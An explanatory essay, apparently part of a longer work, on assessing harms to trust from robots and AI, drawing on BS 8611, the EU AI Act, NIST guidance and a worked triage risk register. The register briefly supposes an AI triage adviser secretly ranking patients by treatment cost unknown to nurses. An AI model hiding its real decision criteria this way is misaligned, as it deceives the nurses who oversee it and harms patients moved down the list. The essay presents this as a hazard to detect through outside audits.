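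The list does not name too much trust in a robot as a hazard. The closest entry is about a robot that "trusts" a human inappropriately. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on the trade site MachineBuilding.net, reproduces this entry and gives the risk as "malign or inadequate human control". That describes the hospital managers' control of the software quite well, since it followed instructions they should never have given it.

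For each hazard, the standard's table lists a risk, a way to reduce it (a mitigation), a comment and a method for checking that the mitigation works. Stahl says assessors should review the hazards with the people and animals who might be affected, and consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. As a rule of thumb, a robot should pose no more risk than a human performing the same task.

BS 8611 is guidance, so a company can't claim to comply with it. The foreword to the 2016 edition states that the guidance doesn't address autonomous systems without a body, so a hospital would have to adapt it for triage software.

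BSI replaced the first edition of BS 8611 in March 2023. It did so because new types of robot had brought new ethical hazards since 2016, according to BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) says the new edition updates the hazard table, the ethical guidelines (Clause 5) and the advice on verification and validation (Clause 7) to help users identify ethical risks better. According to the revision proposal, the suggested mitigations may not be enough in every situation.

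### The robot teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear. The bear recognises its owner's face, tells stories and answers questions using an internet chatbot. In child-minder mode, parents can watch, listen and speak through the bear from another room.

One hazard they identified is that the child may trust the bear too much because she can't tell which mode it is in. She might tell it a secret while her parents are listening. Or, when nobody is listening, she might tell it something she wants her parents to know but is too embarrassed to say to them directly, and then wait for help that never comes.

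Winfield and Winkle rated this risk as high. Their ratings of high, medium or low represent how likely a problem is, not how bad it would be.

To reduce the risk, they suggest a notification when the child-minder mode is on, and using the parents' own voices in that mode instead of the bear's. The voices alone would not be enough, because the child could not tell when a parent was listening silently. The notification would need to last as long as anyone is listening, perhaps as a light that stays on.

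Parents might also trust the bear too much and rely on it to watch the child. Winfield and Winkle thought this so dangerous that they recommended removing the child-minder mode. That would also solve the child's problem, since the bear would then have only one mode. Assessors who considered each row of the table separately might pay for a notification system that the product no longer needs.

Winfield and Winkle did not test any of these mitigations. A team could do so by switching a prototype between modes while children play with it, and asking them every few minutes whether their parents can hear. If children with the notification answered no more accurately than children without it, the team would have to try a different mitigation. Such a test would be user validation, one of six checking methods that BS 8611 suggests. The others are software verification, expert guidance, economic and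 social assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests.

Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, tested a mitigation for a similar hazard. Their humanoid robot, Pepper, coached people through exercises, and they worried that patients or therapists would overestimate its ability to assess how well someone was exercising. They showed 121 people online three videos of the robot with a patient. In one, the robot claimed to be pleased by the patient's progress. In another, it said that it had been programmed and told the patient that her therapist would be impressed. In the third, it coached her without making social conversation.

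People then rated from 1 to 5 how much responsibility the robot and a human therapist should have.

| Measure | No social conversation | Open about being a robot | Claims to have feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's responsibility for monitoring the patient | 2.34 | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| Robot's responsibility for advising the patient | 2.45 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Therapist's responsibility for monitoring the patient | 3.66 | 3.78 | 3.65 |
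| Robot's trustworthiness | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

People gave the more open version slightly less responsibility for monitoring than the version that claimed to have feelings, but there was no clear difference for advising. They rated the two versions about equally trustworthy. This is promising for a mitigation, because people gave the robot less responsibility for a job it did badly without losing trust in it generally. However, some people would find the more open version less motivating. More than half of participants found the robot that claimed to have feelings the most motivating, and about a third chose the more open one.

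Winkle and colleagues concluded that people were unlikely to trust the robot too much, at least consciously. The videos are limited evidence for this, because viewers had nothing to gain or lose by relying on the robot. In an earlier laboratory study, 92 people exercised with the robot themselves. Some objected that it gave feedback on movements it could not monitor closely, and one felt deceived because it hadn't pointed out a mistake. For this reason, Winkle and colleagues recommend testing ethical risks in person. They note that their participants weren't vulnerable people, who might react differently.

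### Trust in current rules and guidance

Laws and standards for AI rarely treat a loss of trust as a harm to the person who loses it. More often, they treat excessive trust as a cause of other harms, or trust in general as a goal.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including software for triaging emergency patients. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* (2026) explains that the oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act thus treats excessive trust as a possible cause of harm to health, safety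 or rights.

Article 14 names automation bias but not the opposite tendency, to reject good advice. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the output, but a provider could satisfy the requirement about automation bias with a warning that makes nurses doubt all of the system's advice. The requirement is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is difficult to prove because it may be impossible to establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided. They suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

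Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, what specific harms it may cause, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Loss of trust is not a separate item, but a hospital could record it as a cause of harm if, for instance, patients might avoid treatment because of it.

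Neither article applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as some medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

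The same regulation lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments in the assessment under Article 27, and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for it. This will save work, but a data protection assessment is unlikely to mention a nurse who ignores accurate advice. The regulation also softened employers' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and they now have to take measures to support AI literacy instead. Articles 14 and 27 don't cover someone who asks a general chatbot about an ailing parent, because that use isn't on the high-risk list.

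The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It focuses on trustworthiness, which it divides into characteristics such as safety, reliability, transparency and fairness, so it mostly treats trust as a goal that organisations reach by building systems that deserve it. Its examples of harm include damage to an organisation's reputation, which is close to counting lost trust as a harm to the organisation, though not to the user.

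NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists twelve risks, one of which is about how people and AI systems interact. This risk includes over-reliance, automation bias and emotional entanglement, but also algorithm aversion, so NIST recognises that both too much and too little trust can cause harm. Under another risk, NIST warns that false AI-generated content could erode public trust in true information.

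ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. ISO presents it as a way to support transparency, accountability and trust, so trust is a goal of the assessment. Assessors can still record harm to trust as an effect, but they would have to think of it themselves.

### A risk register for a triage adviser

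A risk register is a table in which an organisation records each hazard, who is responsible for it and what they are doing about it. The example below is for a hospital whose nurses rank waiting patients, see an AI adviser's ranking and then make the final decision. When two patients are equally urgent, the adviser follows the hospital's published policy of treating children first. All the numbers are invented.

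To find hazards, the hospital could use EHAZOP, an ethical version of a method that industrial engineers use. The website Stories and Computing recommends it for robots that deal with the public and notes that it also works for AI without a body. A team combines each function of a system with guidewords such as "late", "too much" and "as well as". For "late", the team might ask what happens if the ranking arrives after a nurse has called the next patient. "As well as" stands for side effects that users don't notice, such as nurses gradually reading fewer patient records.

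The first part of the register records who could be harmed, how often the hazard arises and how bad the result could be.

| Hazard | People affected | Exposure per year | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses follow bad advice about urgency | Patients whom the adviser ranks too low | 200 disagreements in which the nurse was right | High, because a delay can be fatal |
| Nurses reject good advice about urgency | Patients whom the nurse ranks too low | 800 disagreements in which the adviser was right | High, because a delay can be fatal |
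| The adviser follows a secret priority | Patients it disadvantages, and nurses who carry it out unknowingly | All 40,000 patients it ranks | High |
| Patients avoid the hospital after news of a fault | Local people who need urgent care | 300,000 residents | None for most, possibly fatal for a few |
| Nurses treat a disputed policy as beyond question | Adults who wait longer because children go first | 500 disagreements about priorities | Disputed |

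The second part shows how the hospital would notice each problem and respond. The first two indicators are the rates of appropriate reliance, measured by comparing nurses' decisions before and after advice.

| Hazard | Indicator | Threshold for action | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses follow bad advice about urgency | How often nurses keep a right first choice against wrong advice | Below 50% | The adviser marks the cases it is unsure about |
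| Nurses reject good advice about urgency | How often nurses switch from a wrong first choice to right advice | Below 80% | Nurses see the results of past disagreements |
| The adviser follows a secret priority | Outside auditors change only the cost of a patient's treatment and check the ranking | Any change in the ranking | Published criteria, and no changes without outside approval |
| Patients avoid the hospital after news of a fault | Arrivals with chest pain, compared with nearby hospitals | A fall of 10% in a month | The hospital explains exactly what failed and offers ranking by staff alone |
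| Nurses treat a disputed policy as beyond question | Local people's views of the policy, and how often nurses discuss such cases | A third of local people object, or nurses stop discussing cases | The adviser labels these recommendations as policy, and the hospital reviews the policy with patients |

None of the indicators is a rating of how much nurses or patients trust the adviser, because they could rate it highly while unaware of a secret rule. Trust surveys could still help the hospital explain a change in an indicator.

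The thresholds also reflect value judgments. By setting a stricter threshold for good advice than for bad, the hospital accepts that nurses will sometimes follow bad advice in exchange for the adviser's help in the larger number of cases where it is right.

### What a general warning does

Suppose the hospital finds that nurses follow the adviser in 90% of disagreements about urgency, whether or not it is right. The nurses therefore resist only 10% of its bad advice, well below the threshold. The managers consider putting a warning on every screen reading "This system makes mistakes. Use your own judgement." They expect the warning to reduce the share of advice that nurses follow to 70%.

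The other option is to show a warning only when the adviser is unsure. Suppose it flags 200 of the 1,000 disagreements, and is wrong in 160 of those and right in 40. Suppose also that nurses follow 15% of the flagged advice and 90% of the rest, and that one mistake in ten seriously harms a patient.

| Invented annual figures | No warning | Warning on every screen | Warning on doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
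| Bad advice followed | 180 | 140 | 60 |
| Good advice rejected | 80 | 240 | 110 |
| Patients seriously harmed by bad advice followed | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| Patients seriously harmed by good advice rejected | 8 | 24 | 11 |
| All patients seriously harmed | 26 | 38 | 17 |

With the general warning, nurses follow bad advice 40 fewer times, as the managers wanted. But they also reject good advice 160 more times, and 12 more patients come to serious harm. Someone who checked only for automation bias would miss this and judge the warning a success.

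The general warning fails because it lowers trust by the same amount whether the advice is good or bad. For each percentage point drop in how often nurses follow the adviser, they reject two more pieces of bad advice and eight more pieces of good advice. The warning would reduce total harm only if following bad advice were, on average, more than four times as dangerous as rejecting good advice. That is possible if the adviser's mistakes tend to involve rare, deadly conditions. The hospital should therefore find out how serious each kind of mistake is before it decides.

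If nurses can't tell good advice from bad and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, following every recommendation would seriously harm 20 patients, fewer than with no warning or a general one. Only the warning on doubtful cases would lead to less harm, because it gives nurses some information about which advice to reject.

The benefit of a warning depends on how accurately the adviser flags the cases it gets wrong. If it flagged 200 cases at random, its advice would be wrong in about 40 of them and right in 160. Nurses would then follow bad advice 150 times and reject good advice 200 times, with serious harm to 35 patients, which is worse than having no warning. The small models that Dickerson and colleagues trained on kidney decisions expressed indecision mostly in the wrong cases, so a hospital would need to test the flags before relying on them.

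These calculations cover only urgency, which the hospital can check against patients' records, and don't work for the 500 disagreements about priorities. With the general warning, nurses would reject the children-first policy 150 times a year instead of 50. The managers who wrote the policy would count the 100 extra rejections as mistakes, while people who think the policy is unfair would count them as mistakes avoided. The hospital should report these rejections separately, because adding them to the total harm would conceal this moral disagreement.

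### Whether trust can be scored

Critics may doubt that a risk register can capture trust, and even supporters of ethical risk assessment admit that there are no agreed measures for over-trust. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues add in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* that the same product may pose different risks to people from different cultures, or to different individuals. When they assessed Purrble, a soft toy that helps upset children calm down, they rated the risk that it would disturb family relationships "L/M/H" (low, medium or high) because the risk depended on the family.

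A register can still be useful without a precise score. Winfield and Winkle could recommend removing the bear's child-minder mode without measuring exactly how much parents would trust it. They only had to recognise that parents might rely on it and that the results could be terrible. Where numbers help, a hospital can count decisions and their consequences, as in the triage register, and give a range when it is unsure.

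This reply works for mistakes about urgency but not for every harm to trust. A secret cost rule breaches the nurses' trust even in a month when it delays no patients, so counting delayed patients would understate the harm. A yes-or-no test suits this case better, so the register treats any change in the ranking as a failure. When people dispute the priorities, no count of mistakes would satisfy both sides, and a register can only record the disagreement and who is affected.

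### Who bears the harm

A second problem arises when assessors multiply a harm's likelihood by its severity. A 50% chance of a harm rated 2 and a 20% chance of a harm rated 5 both score 1, although the first might be an hour's anxiety and the second a lasting injury. Adding up the results for everyone can also hide the fact that one group does badly.

Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 disagreements about urgency concern patients who don't speak the local language. The adviser depends on written notes, which are often poor for these patients, so it is right in only 30 of the 100. Without a warning, nurses still follow it 90% of the time.

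| Mistakes per year (invented) | Nurses alone | Nurses with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who don't speak the local language | 30 | 66 |
| Everyone else | 770 | 194 |
| Total | 800 | 260 |

The total falls by two-thirds, and the adviser easily meets BS 8611's rule of thumb that a robot should be no riskier than a human. But mistakes more than double for patients who don't speak the local language. If these patients heard only that the adviser had made the department safer, they would trust it for a reason that didn't apply to them.

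The hospital can limit the harm allowed to each group, regardless of gains to other groups. For example, if a group would be worse off with the adviser than with nurses alone, the hospital could have nurses rank those patients themselves. Article 27 helps a little, because it requires hospitals to identify the groups that a system may affect.

The limits depend on having enough cases and choosing the right groups to check. With 100 cases, a change from 30 mistakes to 66 is too large to be chance, but with five cases the hospital would learn very little. A team in which nobody has ever needed an interpreter might not think to check results for patients who do, which is a practical reason to include patients in the assessment.

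### Protecting the user or the firm

Companies have their own reasons to worry about lost trust. Suppose a hospital learns that its AI adviser ranked twelve patients with a rare condition too low. Telling the nurses will lower their trust. If the hospital's risk register lists "loss of trust" as the hazard and a staff survey as the indicator, keeping quiet will look safer. The nurses would then follow bad advice about the next patient with the condition.

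A company that reads "loss of trust" in BS 8611 as "loss of customers" could fill in the table correctly and still protect mainly itself, even though the standard lists deception as a hazard and doesn't recommend secrecy. NIST's framework may tempt companies to do the same because it includes damage to reputation among possible harms, although it also covers harm to people.

One defence of risk assessment is that a firm's reputation often depends on treating users well. Winfield and colleagues mention My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that Germany banned for privacy reasons. Its manufacturer might have kept it on sale by taking children's privacy seriously. This defence is weaker when users can't see the harm. Nurses can't easily tell from a ranking that cost influenced it, and a patient who was moved down the list may never find out.

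The hospital can reduce the conflict of interest if it describes each hazard as something that happens to people. If the hazard were "Nurses continue to follow advice that the hospital knows to be faulty", keeping quiet about a fault would raise the recorded risk instead of lowering it. The hospital could also let outsiders run the audits and publish the results, including the failures. These steps cost money and may embarrass the hospital, so some organisations will take them only if a regulator or a large customer insists.

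Winfield and colleagues recognise that adopting every mitigation might make a robot toy harder to sell, and they leave open whether the company could still earn an adequate return. They see considerable value in a quality mark for responsibly designed robot toys, which would let a company gain customers by being careful. For such a mark to protect users, the body that awards it would need to see the company's records of complaints and failures, including unpublished ones.
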